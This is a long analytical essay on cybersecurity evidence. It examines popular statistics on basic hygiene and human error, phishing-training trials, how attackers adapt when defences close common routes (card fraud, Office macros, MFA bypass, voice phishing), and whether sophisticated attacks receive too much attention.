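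These percentages are shares of techniques, calculated without data on any company's actual breaches. Suppose an intrusion must pass through five stages, with four possible techniques at each. Controls that block three of the four at every stage cover 75% of the techniques, but an attacker who uses the fourth at each stage gets through. Controls that block all four techniques at one stage and none elsewhere stop every intrusion, even though they cover only 20% of the techniques.

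The results for individual types of attack show the same problem. CIS (2021) gives the basic controls a score of 83% for targeted intrusions and 78% for ransomware. If the scores measured protection, basic controls would work better against targeted attackers than against ransomware gangs, which is hard to believe. The model is more useful for finding techniques that a company's controls don't address.

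CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* also draws a conclusion about prevention from breach counts. It says Verizon's data show that basic practices "still provide the most effective defense". But those data leave out organisations that avoided an incident, whether or not they used such practices.

### Where "hygiene stops 80% of attacks" came from

The claim that basic security stops 80% of attacks goes back at least to a speech by Iain Lobban, then director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The Atlantic Council's *British Intell Chief* dates the speech to 12 October 2010. Brecknell reported in Civil Service World that Lobban offered a "professional rule of thumb" that good practice would solve 80% of the government's cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

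An official's rough estimate about weaknesses in government systems soon turned into a statistic about attacks on everyone. The trade publication PCR reported that basic discipline could thwart 80% of cyber attacks. By September 2012, the University of Southampton's *GCHQ warns of cyber-security threat* (2012) credited the simplest practices with defeating 80% of "known attacks". The estimate and the statistic are not equivalent, because an organisation that fixes eight of its ten weaknesses may still suffer every attack that uses the other two.

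Microsoft has published higher figures. In 2021 it said that basic hygiene protected against 98% of attacks, and its *Basic cyber hygiene prevents 99% of attacks* later raised the figure to 99%, with a graphic from the company's 2023 report. Any such percentage depends on what counts as an attack. If 990,000 of a million attacks are automated password guesses, a company that blocks only those has stopped 99% of attacks but let in the other 10,000.

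### How far the evidence supports "most"

Basic controls clearly stop most attacks if every automated login attempt counts as an attack. MFA also stops most attempts to take over an account with a stolen password. Google's and Microsoft's data both support this, even after allowing generously for the data's weaknesses.

It is plausible but unproven that basic controls prevent most breaches of whole organisations. The evidence is strongest for fast patching and a smaller attack surface, and Di Tizio and colleagues' model also supports fast patching. But the Israeli firms with six controls reported attacks about half as often as the others, which is a smaller reduction than "most" implies, and confounding may explain part of it. The evidence for reductions of 80% or more is weaker. Some of the Cyber Essentials figures may be biased by self-selection, and others lack a comparison group. Marsh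 McLennan's ratio for enforced settings, equivalent to about 82% fewer incidents, relies on a comparison with the 4% of companies that lacked them. A company that applies these controls everywhere can reasonably expect far fewer break-ins by opportunistic criminals, but nobody can say with confidence whether the reduction would be 40% or 90%.

There is much less evidence about attackers who want one particular victim. Of these studies, only Google's measures such attacks directly, and its 453 challenges concern attempts to log in to individual accounts. Pye Tait Consulting notes that Cyber Essentials does not address advanced, targeted attacks. Joyce's testimony suggests that well-run networks slow down state attackers too, but it does not show how much basic controls alone contribute.

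## Whether human error causes most breaches

Most of the controls in these studies are technical. Many people in the industry think staff behaviour matters more because they have heard that human error causes 95% or 88% of breaches, but neither figure measures that. The 95% describes security incidents, many much less serious than a breach, and the 88% comes from British reports that mostly concerned misdirected messages and lost paperwork. Verizon more carefully reports that 62% of breaches have a "human element", but this includes many in which nobody has identified a mistake by the victim's staff.

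### The 95% figure

The 95% figure probably comes from IBM's 2014 Cyber Security Intelligence Index, which covered nearly 1,000 clients of the company's security service. According to SC Media's *“Human error” contributes to nearly all cyber incidents, study finds*, IBM found that human error was involved in more than 95% of the incidents it investigated in 2013. IBM counted clicking on a phishing link, misconfigured systems, poor patching, weak or default passwords, and lost laptops as human error, so much of what it measured was a lack of basic controls.

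An incident in IBM's index was also not necessarily a breach. The average client's security devices recorded 91 million events in the year. IBM classed 16,900 of these as attacks and 109 as incidents, meaning that an analyst took a closer look. The second most common kind of incident was a sustained probe or scan, in which an outsider looks for a way in and may never find one.

IBM's wording was fairly modest. Its report called human error a "contributing factor", according to Awareity's *IBM Security Services 2014 Cyber Security Intelligence Index* (2015), and its blog, Security Intelligence, wrote that incidents "involve" human error. But by June 2014 a trade press article, Security Magazine's *95% of Successful Security Attacks are the Result of Human Error* (2014), had already replaced incidents with successful attacks and presented human error as their cause rather than a contributing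 factor.

The figure appeared again six years later in Oliver Wyman's *Governments Worldwide Have a Duty to Improve Public Cyber Literacy* (2020), which attributed almost 95% of "cybersecurity issues" to human error. Two months later, a World Economic Forum blog post, *After reading, writing and arithmetic, the 4th 'r' of literacy is cyber-risk* (2020), gave the figure and attributed it only to "studies". The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) then repeated the 95% and cited the blog post. The figure therefore probably comes from IBM, but the link is undocumented.

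*Why Misinformation in Cybersecurity Has Real Consequences* (Mahdy, 2026) traces the 95% figure to survey answers, which conflicts with SC Media's account of IBM's data. There may be more than one 95% figure. CyberMaterial's *Human Error Drives 95% of Data Breaches* gives the same percentage for 2024, from a study that also asked organisations what they expected to happen next. It lists Change Healthcare as an example and attributes that breach to phishing emails, although Witty told Congress only that the criminals had used stolen credentials.

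### The 88% figure

In 2018 the investigations firm Kroll analysed reports that organisations had made to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Kroll's press release, which Conventus Law (2018) republished, attributes 2,124 of the past year's reports to human error and 292 to deliberate cyber incidents:

2,124 ÷ (2,124 + 292) = 88%

The Register's *Cock-ups, rather than conspiracies, top self-reported data breaches* (2018) lists the errors. Organisations had emailed data to the wrong person (447 reports), posted it to the wrong person (441), lost paperwork or had it stolen (438), or failed to black out confidential details (256). The 51 phishing cases were among the cyber incidents, so the 88% excludes cases in which an employee fell for a phishing message.

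The 88% also leaves out reports that didn't specify the type of breach. The ICO received 3,156 reports that year, so the 2,124 errors make up 67% of the total. More than a third of all reports came from the health sector, where reporting was already mandatory.

A news headline had attributed 88% of UK data breaches to human error, "not cyberattacks". *Why Do People Make Mistakes?* (2019), by Tessian, a company that sold email security software, cited that headline for a statement about data breaches in general. The next year Tessian and Jeff Hancock, a communication professor at Stanford, published *The Psychology of Human Error*, based on a survey of 2,000 professionals in the US and UK about their own mistakes at work. Such a survey can't show what share of breaches human error causes, and the 88% is not among the findings in Tessian's summary, *Research Shows How To Prevent Mistakes Before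 They Become Breaches* (2020). Tessian most likely reused the older figure as background.

Stanford's name made the figure more impressive. Sjouwerman (2021), in *Stanford Research*, a post for the security training company KnowBe4, cited the figure as proof that about nine in ten breaches "are caused by your users". Security Today's *Just Why Are So Many Cyber Breaches Due to Human Error?* (2022) then described IBM's 95% as "similar research". But for these figures, IBM counted a click on a phishing link as human error, whereas Kroll counted phishing as a cyberattack.

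Even data from the same regulator can support either answer, depending on how breaches are classified. MacRae, in *Almost All 2019 UK Data Breaches Were Caused By Human Error*, reports that the data analysis firm CybSafe attributed 90% of cyber breaches reported to the ICO in 2019 to user mistakes. CybSafe counted phishing, the most common cause, as a user mistake.

### Verizon's "human element"

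Verizon's metric is better because it covers confirmed breaches and has a published definition. In the 2022 and 2023 editions, a breach had a human element if it involved an error, a social attack such as phishing, misuse by an insider, or stolen credentials. In 2024 Verizon excluded malicious insiders from the metric to show more clearly what security awareness could affect.

| Edition | Breaches with a human element |
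|---|---|
| 2021 | 85% |
| 2022 | 82% |
| 2023 | 74% |
| 2024 (malicious insiders removed) | 68% |
| 2025 | 60% |
| 2026 | 62% |

The decline since 2021 is poor evidence that staff have become more careful. Verizon described the 68% in 2024 as roughly the same as the year before, so the new definition seems to explain most of that year's drop. It also described the 60% in 2025 as roughly unchanged, although it had published 68% a year earlier. As more breaches exploit vulnerabilities, the human share also falls, even if people make just as many mistakes.

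Verizon's human-element metric leaves out a break-in through a software flaw if the attacker deceived nobody and used no stolen credentials. Verizon's coding scheme limits "error" to accidental acts and omissions, so a company's decision to postpone a patch doesn't count, even if it turns out badly. IBM's index did count poor patching, so the same breach could be human error in IBM's index and have no human element in Verizon's metric.

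Recorded mistakes and deception account for less than half of the 62%. Social actions appear in 21% of the breaches in the 2026 edition, and Verizon classes 8% as miscellaneous errors, so together they cover at most 29%. Much of the rest must come from stolen credentials, which appear in 36% of breaches. Some users lost their passwords by typing them into a fake login page or installing pirated software, but an attacker can also steal a password from a company's server without the user doing anything wrong.

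The people who make the errors are often not the ones who receive the training. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, notes in its summary of Verizon's 2023 Data Breach Investigations Report that errors accounted for roughly 10% of breaches, and that IT administrators and developers made the vast majority of those errors.

These distinctions are often lost when others repeat the figure, as happened with the older figures. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* restates the 62% as the share of incidents that involved "unintentional user actions".

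### Four descriptions of the Colonial Pipeline breach

SoS-VO's *How User Experience and Behavioural Science Can Guide Smart Cybersecurity* states that human error was responsible for 82% of breaches, the same percentage as Verizon's human element in 2022. It gives Colonial Pipeline as an example and blames a compromised, reused password. That is one of at least four reasonable ways to classify the breach:

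| Classification | What went wrong | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| User error | Somebody reused a password | Training, or a password manager |
| Missing control | The VPN profile had no second factor | MFA on every remote login |
| Poor design | A profile that nobody was meant to use still worked | Automatic removal of old accounts |
| Crime | DarkSide broke in and demanded money | Arrests and seizure of ransoms |

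The evidence for user error is the weakest of the four, because Blount didn't know how the criminals had got the password. Under Verizon's rules, the breach would count as involving a human element whether or not an employee had been careless, because the criminals used stolen credentials.

### The case for the claim and the objections

There is a serious argument for emphasising human error even without the 95% figure. *Cyber Threat Literacy, AI Disruption Top Risks to an Organization's People* (Insurance Journal, 2026) points out that phishing works only if somebody makes a mistake or is fooled. CIS argues that training builds a layer of defence that technical controls alone can't replace. For example, the Marks & Spencer intruders reportedly got in by deceiving a help desk. A fraudulent invoice may also contain no malicious code for software to detect.

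Accidental breaches can do a lot of harm. According to Slaughter and May's *You've been warned*, about 75% of the breaches reported to the ICO in the first quarter of 2025 were non-cyber. The law firm gives the Ministry of Defence's accidental disclosure of personal data from a scheme for relocating Afghans as an example of how harmful such breaches can be. If "breach" means any reportable loss of personal data, human error may well cause most breaches in Britain, but this has little to do with how attackers get in.

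Researchers in usable security, who study how people cope with security rules and tools, object that many apparent mistakes are reasonable responses to bad design. Anne Adams and Angela Sasse made the classic case in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), using 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews. Employees who had to remember many passwords and change them often chose weak ones or wrote them down. Security departments had also told them little about the threats, so they had to guess which precautions mattered. A company that called this carelessness would still get the same behaviour from new employees under the same rules.

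People are similarly limited in their ability to spot phishing. Tessian's 2019 report describes an experiment in which the psychologists Helen Jones and John Towse asked more than 200 people to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. The participants judged about two-thirds of the emails correctly, and nobody got them all right. Those given five minutes did somewhat worse than those with unlimited time. Employees have other work to do, so a defence that needs all of them to judge every email correctly will fail.

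Safety researchers have made a more general version of this objection. Psychologist James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) distinguishes the active failures of people such as pilots and plant operators from latent conditions that designers and managers created long before an accident. Sidney Dekker's *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* treats error as a symptom of deeper trouble and a reason to continue an investigation. On his view, a "root cause" is just the place where investigators stopped looking. If they stop when they learn that an employee clicked a link, they won't ask why one click gave an intruder access to the whole network.

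People design networks and set budgets, so an investigator who traces the causes back far enough will find a human decision behind almost every breach. If every such decision counts as human error, the term covers nearly all breaches and doesn't help anyone choose between remedies. The claim that human error causes most breaches is informative only if the term is defined narrowly, for example as a slip by an ordinary employee, and there is no good evidence that such slips cause most breaches.

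Blame can also make breaches worse by discouraging people from reporting them. Security Today cites a Tessian finding that one in four employees whose mistake led to an attack lost their job within about a year. In the 2020 survey, 50% of workers aged 18 to 30 admitted to a mistake with security consequences, but only 10% of those over 51 did. Hancock suggested that older workers might be more ashamed to admit mistakes. If so, the gap partly reflects mistakes that the security team never hears about.

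### Trials of phishing training

The usual remedy for human error is training, and researchers have tested it in large trials. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of several kinds of training, which appeared when someone fell for a simulated message.

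Ho and colleagues found that training reduced the phishing failure rate by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of message mattered much more. About 2% of recipients fell for a request to update their Outlook password, but 31% fell for a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end of the study, more than half of the employees had clicked on at least one phishing link. There was no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and how likely they were to fail.

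The effect was small partly because few people paid attention. In about three-quarters of cases, they spent a minute or less on the training page. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for later messages, but they had chosen to finish it and were probably more careful anyway. The 1.7-point result doesn't have this problem because it is based on random assignment.

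An earlier trial, *School of Phish* (Kumaraguru et al., 2009), tested similar training on 515 volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University and found a larger benefit. Trained participants were still better at avoiding phishing after 28 days, and a second lesson made them less likely to give information to a fake website. Training can therefore help willing people, but the San Diego result is a better guide to what an employer can expect, because it covers a whole workforce for longer.

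A third trial gave even less support for training. Daniele Lain and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Training after a failed test didn't make employees more resistant to phishing and may have made them more susceptible. But warnings on suspicious emails helped, and employees' reports of phishing allowed the company to detect new campaigns quickly.

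As with MFA, a low failure rate per person can still make at least one failure likely across a company. According to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the median click rate in simulated email phishing was 1.4%. If 200 employees each have a 1.4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 94%. Even if training halved the click rate, a far larger effect than these trials suggest, the chance would still be 75%.

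### What remains of the claim

People are involved in most of the breaches that Verizon counts, but teaching them to be careful wouldn't necessarily prevent most of those breaches. Phishing is the first step in 16% of breaches. Even if training prevented half of these, and none of the attackers found another way in, the total would fall by only 8%.

Forrester's *Breaking Down Human-Element Breaches To Improve Cybersecurity* concludes, more practically, that technical controls have to protect people who will sometimes be fooled. A security key, for example, protects even an employee who believes a fake login page is real. A rule that staff must confirm new bank details by calling a known number can stop a false invoice that looks genuine. Mahdy warns that the 95% figure can lead companies to do too much awareness training and spend too little on automation, secure configuration and dividing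 up networks.

Some training is still worthwhile, particularly in how to report a suspicious message or an embarrassing mistake. FireEye discovered the SolarWinds backdoor because its staff noticed an extra phone on an employee's account and asked about it. Statistics on human error don't include the times people keep an attacker out.

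## How attackers adapt when common routes are closed

The estimate that halving successful phishing would prevent 8% of breaches assumes that the attackers it stops give up. Some will try another method or another victim instead, which criminologists call displacement. If a control closes a route that accounts for a share *s* of breaches, and a share *d* of the attackers it stops get in some other way, total breaches fall by:

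*s* × (1 − *d*)

Phishing is the first step in 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Stopping all of it would prevent 16% of breaches if every blocked attacker gave up, 8% if half of them found another way in, and none if they all did. There is no good estimate of what share of blocked attackers find another way into company networks, but there are records of what attackers did after defenders closed several common routes.

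### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists have studied the same question for burglary, street drug dealing and other offences. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, and concluded that displacement was the exception. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that the evaluations tested for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of the tests. In 27% they found a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell among places or targets that the project had not protected. In the 13 studies with enough data for a comparison, displacement to nearby places was on average smaller than the gain from the project.

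The 26% measures how often researchers saw any displacement, not how much of the crime moved, so it is not an estimate of *d*. Nearly half of the tests concerned movement to other places, and only 49 concerned a change of method, the kind of displacement that matters most for hacking. Researchers saw a change of method in 11 of those 49, though few evaluations were set up to detect it. In Liverpool, for example, burglars gradually began to enter more often from the front after gates closed off the alleys behind houses, but burglary still fell substantially.

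One reason for such results, according to the European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), is that many offenders stop when an easy target disappears. Hackers may be less likely to stop. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals and people who want money are more likely to switch than casual offenders. Unlike a burglar, a ransomware gang can also reach a new victim without travelling.

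The evaluations may have missed some displacement, because offenders can switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) found that about half of all property crime was online by then. A study that counts only burglaries would miss any burglars who switched to online crime, though this figure doesn't prove that any did.

### Card fraud after chip-and-PIN

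The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds fixed data, which a thief can copy onto a blank card. A chip produces a new value for each payment, so copied data is useless in a shop that checks the chip. Britain introduced chip cards with PINs between October 2003 and 2006. *Chip-and-PIN* (King, 2012) reports that fraud with lost or stolen cards fell every year and by 2010 was 61% lower than in 2004.

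But the chip did not protect online or telephone payments, and British cards still had a magnetic stripe that worked abroad. Hayashi and Sullivan (2013), in *Fees, Fraud and Regulation*, report that fraud on remote payments rose from £183 million in 2005 to £328 million in 2008. Counterfeit fraud rose from £97 million to £170 million as criminals used copied cards in countries without chips. Online shopping was also growing, so some of the increase in remote fraud would have happened anyway.

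Total losses then fell from £620 million in 2008 to £321 million in 2011. Other European countries had adopted chips by then, and more British online shops had begun to ask for extra proof of identity. Losses later rose to £566 million in 2017, but spending rose too. Fraud cost about 14 pence per £100 spent in 2004 and 7 pence in 2017, according to King's first study and its sequel, *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019).

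Some fraudsters may have moved from card fraud to other kinds of fraud. British losses from online banking fraud rose from £51 million in 2011 to £121 million in 2017. Banks recorded another £236 million in losses in 2017 from customers whom fraudsters had persuaded to send the money themselves, but they only began keeping such records that year, so we can't tell how much of this fraud was new. In France, online card fraud fell sharply in 2016 and 2017 as banks and shops strengthened their checks, while cheque fraud grew by 9% in 2017.

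The United States began switching to chip cards in 2015, but the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found no surge in online debit card fraud afterwards. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the fraud rate rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 in the two years before the switch and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. One likely reason is that American companies already had fairly good defences against online fraud, so the US case may be weaker evidence against displacement than it first appears.

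Another explanation is that the old route stayed open. Criminals could still use the magnetic stripe, and many payments needed no PIN. Hayashi (2025) found in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* that the counterfeit rate on these networks had not fallen. Hayashi (2026) reports in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* that in-person fraud on them cost 14.2 cents per $100 in 2023, compared with 1.0 in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area. The foreign figures include credit cards, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. American online fraud rates were higher too. Criminals may keep using their old methods after a new control is introduced because those methods still work.

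### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. For years criminals emailed documents with malicious macros and persuaded recipients to switch them on. Microsoft announced in October 2021 and February 2022 that it would block two kinds of macro by default, and began doing so in 2022.

The email security company Proofpoint counted campaigns before and after these announcements. Its *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that the use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, campaigns with Windows shortcut files or container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, rose by nearly 175%. Shortcut files alone rose by 1,675%, probably from a very small base. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre saw similar substitutes (NCSC Ireland, 2022), so the change wasn't confined to Proofpoint's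 customers.

Criminals adapted quickly, many of them before the block on macros was fully in place. When one group adopted a new technique, others copied it within weeks or months, according to Vumetric's *No more macros?* (2023). By mid-2023, macros had almost disappeared from the campaigns Proofpoint observed, Computer Weekly (2023) reported.

Container files worked because Windows marked the container as coming from the internet but not the document inside it. Microsoft closed this gap for disk images in November 2022. IBM later saw criminals turn to web links and PDF files, probably because no company can block every email that contains one. In 2025, dozens of groups used a technique called ClickFix, according to Mandiant. A web page shows a fake error message or identity check and persuades the visitor to run the kind of command that a macro used to run automatically.

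None of these substitutes needed rare skill or secret knowledge. The repeated changes must have taken criminals some time, and Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* says the changes affected everyone from petty criminals to the experienced groups behind major ransomware attacks. But Proofpoint counted campaigns, not infections, so its figures don't show whether the block reduced the number of victims.

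### What followed MFA

Most attackers who target accounts haven't adapted to MFA. More than 97% of the identity attacks that Microsoft saw in its 2025 reporting year were still attempts on passwords (The Record, *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*). So many accounts have no second factor that someone who guesses passwords in bulk can skip the protected ones and try the rest. Only 41% of Microsoft's business customers used MFA in 2024 (ITPro, *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*). Even organisations with MFA often leave gaps, particularly in accounts that software uses (Help Net Security, *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*).

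An attacker who wants a particular protected account can instead steal the session token that keeps its user logged in. The victim enters a password and second factor on a fake page, which relays them to the real site and captures the token that comes back. The attacker can then use the token without a new login, as in the Drift thefts. Daily Security Review's *Microsoft* describes a 2026 campaign of this kind that hit 35,000 users in 26 countries.

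Approval fatigue works against MFA that asks the user to approve a prompt on a phone. An attacker who already has the password keeps trying to log in until the user gives in and approves a prompt. Uber said that an intruder got into a contractor's account this way in September 2022. Microsoft has since required users of its phone app to type in a number shown on the login screen, so an absent-minded tap is no longer enough.

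Other attackers deceive people who can grant them access. Mandiant describes a group, UNC3944, that phoned help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords and changes to MFA, much as the Marks & Spencer intruders reportedly did. In a separate campaign in the first half of 2025, callers persuaded employees to authorise a fake version of a business application, which could then access the company's data.

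All of this takes more work than guessing passwords, but it soon stopped being unusual. Proofpoint (2023) described MFA bypass and telephone-based attacks as techniques that criminals had turned into commodities. A criminal can now rent a kit that runs the fake login page, though the security keys in Google's study would still defeat it.

Microsoft's statement that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks is mostly about attempts on passwords, so it is a poor guide to how well MFA works against attackers who have adapted to it.

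### From email to the telephone

Mandiant's investigations contain the longest record of a common route in decline:

| Year | Cases that began with email phishing |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 22% |
| 2023 | 17% |
| 2024 | 14% |
| 2025 | 6% |

Voice phishing rose to 11% of cases in 2025. Voice and email phishing together accounted for 17%, the same share as email phishing alone in 2023, so attackers may have changed how they contact their victims more than how often they deceive them. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures leave out voice phishing. Mandiant also refined its categories to separate live conversations from messages, which may explain some of the latest fall in email phishing.

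Better email defences could plausibly have caused the decline, but this has not been established. Phishing stayed at 16% of initial access in the last two editions of Verizon's report, so the decline may be limited to the kinds of cases Mandiant handles.

Voice phishing is a mundane attack, like email phishing, but it takes more work. One person can send a million emails overnight but can hold only one phone conversation at a time, unless AI does the talking. However, a caller can respond to the victim's doubts, and automated controls are much less likely to stop the attempt, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* points out.

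### Browser hardening

The best evidence that closing a route can force attackers into harder work comes from browsers, whose share of known zero-days fell below 10% in 2025. Charrier and colleagues counted 39 zero-days in operating systems that year, up from 31 in 2024. The methods of attack suggest that these two changes are connected. Modern browsers run web pages in a sandbox, a compartment that keeps malicious code away from the rest of the device. All the sandbox escapes that Google analysed from 2025 exploited the particular operating system or hardware underneath, rather than a general flaw in the sandbox, so an exploit for one kind of device might be useless on another.

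On phones, some attackers had to combine more flaws than before to get the access they wanted. Others settled for less, such as access to a single application.

The growing number of attacks on edge devices is weaker evidence of displacement, because many of them come from state groups, which have different targets from the spyware vendors who attack browsers. Google's data don't show that anyone switched from browsers to firewalls. Firewalls would attract attackers anyway because they are hard to monitor.

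### Moving attackers along or raising their costs

This history could mean that basic controls only move attackers from one easy method to the next, or that each control removes the easiest remaining method, so attackers have to put more effort into each victim and some give up.

The macro episode fits the pessimistic reading best, since criminals found substitutes within months and there is no evidence that they reached fewer victims. British card fraud also fits that reading until 2008, but then it fits the optimistic one, because losses fell by almost half once banks and shops had closed the substitute routes too. Browser hardening also supports the optimistic reading. MFA supports both to some extent, because attackers must do more work to get into a protected account but can still look for an unprotected one.

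Attackers have nearly always switched to other mundane methods. Fraudsters moved to online payments, and hackers moved to disk images, links, stolen tokens and telephone calls. Attackers clearly turned to more exotic methods in only one of these cases, browser hardening, and those attackers already used zero-days. There may have been other cases, since exotic methods would be harder to detect, but there is little sign that ordinary criminals turn to zero-days when their phishing emails are blocked.

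Today's ranking of entry methods therefore overstates how much a whole country would gain by blocking the top one, though nobody knows by how much. The ranking is a better guide for a single company, which benefits even if the attacker moves on to another victim. That benefit shrinks as other companies adopt the same control and attackers run out of easier victims. A company that has relied on phone prompts since 2018 would now need to prepare for token theft and for attackers who call its help desk.

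## Whether attention to sophisticated attacks is misspent

Most attackers who lose one easy method find another easy one, which seems to support the view that defenders should worry less about exotic attacks. That view assumes exotic attacks now get too much attention. There is some evidence of this in what security companies and journalists publish, but very little in how organisations spend their money. Even if the imbalance were proven, it wouldn't settle how organisations should spend additional money.

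### What security companies and journalists write about

Security companies publish free reports on hacking groups, partly to advertise their services. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 629 such reports from 2009 to 2018, along with 71 from independent research centres. A researcher at one security company told them that a case needs "something unique", such as a zero-day, to make it into a public report. Maschmeyer and his colleagues also expected companies to favour reporting on famous attackers and on victims who resemble paying customers.

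They tested this by checking commercial reports for threats to activists, journalists and non-profit groups, whom governments often spy on but who can seldom pay for protection. Only 82 of the reports (13%) mentioned such a threat, and only 22 were mainly about one. APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, appeared in 57 reports, but only 15 of those mentioned civil society. Yet the company SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one APT28 phishing campaign belonged to civil society.

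Cheap attacks on poor victims can go unreported. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, estimated that a phishing campaign against Tibetan activists from early 2016 to mid-2017 cost about $1,000 to run. No security company had written about it. Six months after Citizen Lab's report, one company reported on the same attackers, who were by then using more sophisticated methods.

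This is good evidence that public reports are a poor sample of attacks, but weaker evidence that they favour exotic techniques. Maschmeyer and colleagues classified attackers and victims across the whole collection, but examined sophistication only in three case studies, all from Citizen Lab, which Deibert directs. They also left out reports on ordinary, untargeted crime, so their data can't show how much companies write about it. Only eight of the 629 commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although such spyware is among the most exotic tools in use. So the companies may favour threats to their customers more than exotic threats.

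Journalists then choose among the cases that security companies publish. Maschmeyer and Smeets, in *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, call the result a "double bias". They compared news coverage of different operations and found significantly more stories about those that used zero-days. Destructive operations also got more coverage than espionage, but the difference was not statistically significant.

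However, sophisticated attacks don't always get attention. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky described The Mask as the most advanced campaign of its kind, but few journalists noticed. Its 2018 report on Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted that year's Olympics, led to more than 2,000 news stories. *Unpacking cyberterrorism discourse*, a study of 535 news items from 2008 to 2013, also found that coverage of cyberterrorism is more varied than critics tend to assume.

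### Where the time and money go

Data on security spending by type of threat are thin. The most detailed breakdown comes from Black Hat, a conference that features advanced security research, which surveyed its own attendees. For *Portrait of an Imminent Cyberthreat* (2017), it asked 580 of them to name up to three of their greatest concerns, and up to three of the items that took most of their time and budget:

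| Threat or task | Greatest concerns | Most time | Most budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and other social engineering | 50% | 35% | 23% |
| Sophisticated attacks aimed at the organisation | 45% | 16% | 20% |
| Measuring security and risk | 14% | 35% | 23% |
| Complying with regulations and industry rules | 7% | 32% | 36% |

These are shares of respondents, not of dollars, and about two-thirds of the respondents worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees. A "sophisticated attack" in this survey may begin with a phishing email. Even so, the answers don't suggest that exotic attacks were using up the budget, since more respondents named compliance as a major expense than named any kind of attack.

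*2015: Time to Rethink Enterprise IT Security* (2015) reported that 57% of Black Hat attendees named sophisticated, targeted attacks among their greatest concerns, while 26% named them among the largest budget items. Black Hat took this gap to mean that companies were neglecting the threats experts feared most, whereas the usual complaint is that sophisticated attacks get too much attention. Black Hat's interpretation depends on experts' fears being a good measure of risk. In *Where Cybersecurity Stands* (2018), 40% of attendees listed compliance among their most time-consuming tasks, 39% listed phishing and 14% listed sophisticated attacks.

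Practitioners also don't clearly agree that exotic attacks get too much publicity. When Black Hat asked in 2017 which topics were overexposed in the media and at conferences, 16% chose sophisticated targeted attacks and 14% chose phishing. Nobody seems to have published a count of conference talks by threat type, which could test these impressions.

Newer surveys also don't show whether companies are wasting money on exotic threats. KPMG (2025) found that 70% of security leaders devoted more than a tenth of their budget to AI-related security, but that can include AI tools for stopping ordinary attacks. In a survey by the training company KnowBe4, 65% of organisations planned to increase their budgets, mainly for email security and training, according to TechIntelPro's *KnowBe4 report from Infosecurity Europe 2025 reveals distraction not sophistication* (2025).

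### Movie plots and the left flank

The best-known argument that people prepare for the wrong threats comes from counterterrorism. Schneier (2005), in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, criticized officials for defending against vivid, specific scenarios, such as terrorists with scuba gear or crop dusters. Such a defence works only if officials guess the plot correctly. If a government spends billions protecting the subway and terrorists bomb a bus instead, it has wasted the money. In his view, officials make these choices because visible measures win votes and because, after an attack, the public will blame them for leaving the target undefended.

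Schneier wanted the money to go to intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the terrorists plan. The equivalents for a company would be good logs, separate networks and backups it has practised restoring. These limit the damage from both exotic and mundane attacks, so his argument gives no reason to ignore sophisticated attackers. It also counts against focusing on a single mundane method, since a company that only blocked Office macros in 2022 would still have been exposed to other methods.

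Roger Grimes made a case more specific to computer security in *Solving the number one problem in computer security* (2015), a white paper for Microsoft. He compared the typical company to an army that keeps losing on its left flank but moves soldiers to anti-aircraft guns because of a rumour that the enemy may one day attack from the sky. Managers, he wrote, ask their staff about a threat in the news when they should ask which attacks are succeeding. A company can report that it has installed 95% of its patches even though the missing 5% are for the programs that attackers exploit most.

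Grimes's remedy was to rank threats by likelihood multiplied by damage, starting with a company's own record of successful attacks. He illustrated the value of such records with Conficker, a worm that began to spread in 2008. People first blamed missing patches, but Microsoft's data showed that most infections came from weak passwords and from USB drives that ran programs automatically. Microsoft then released an update that stopped USB drives from doing this.

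In a later article, which Brown posted on a defence website, Grimes told companies to identify the main causes of successful break-ins and "focus more on them and less on the others". That is close to the popular slogan, but the slogan leaves out damage, which his 2015 formula includes alongside likelihood. The World Economic Forum's *3 steps to conquer cyber-attacks through a data-driven defence* (2022) also includes both, recommending starting with the "most likely and dangerous threats".

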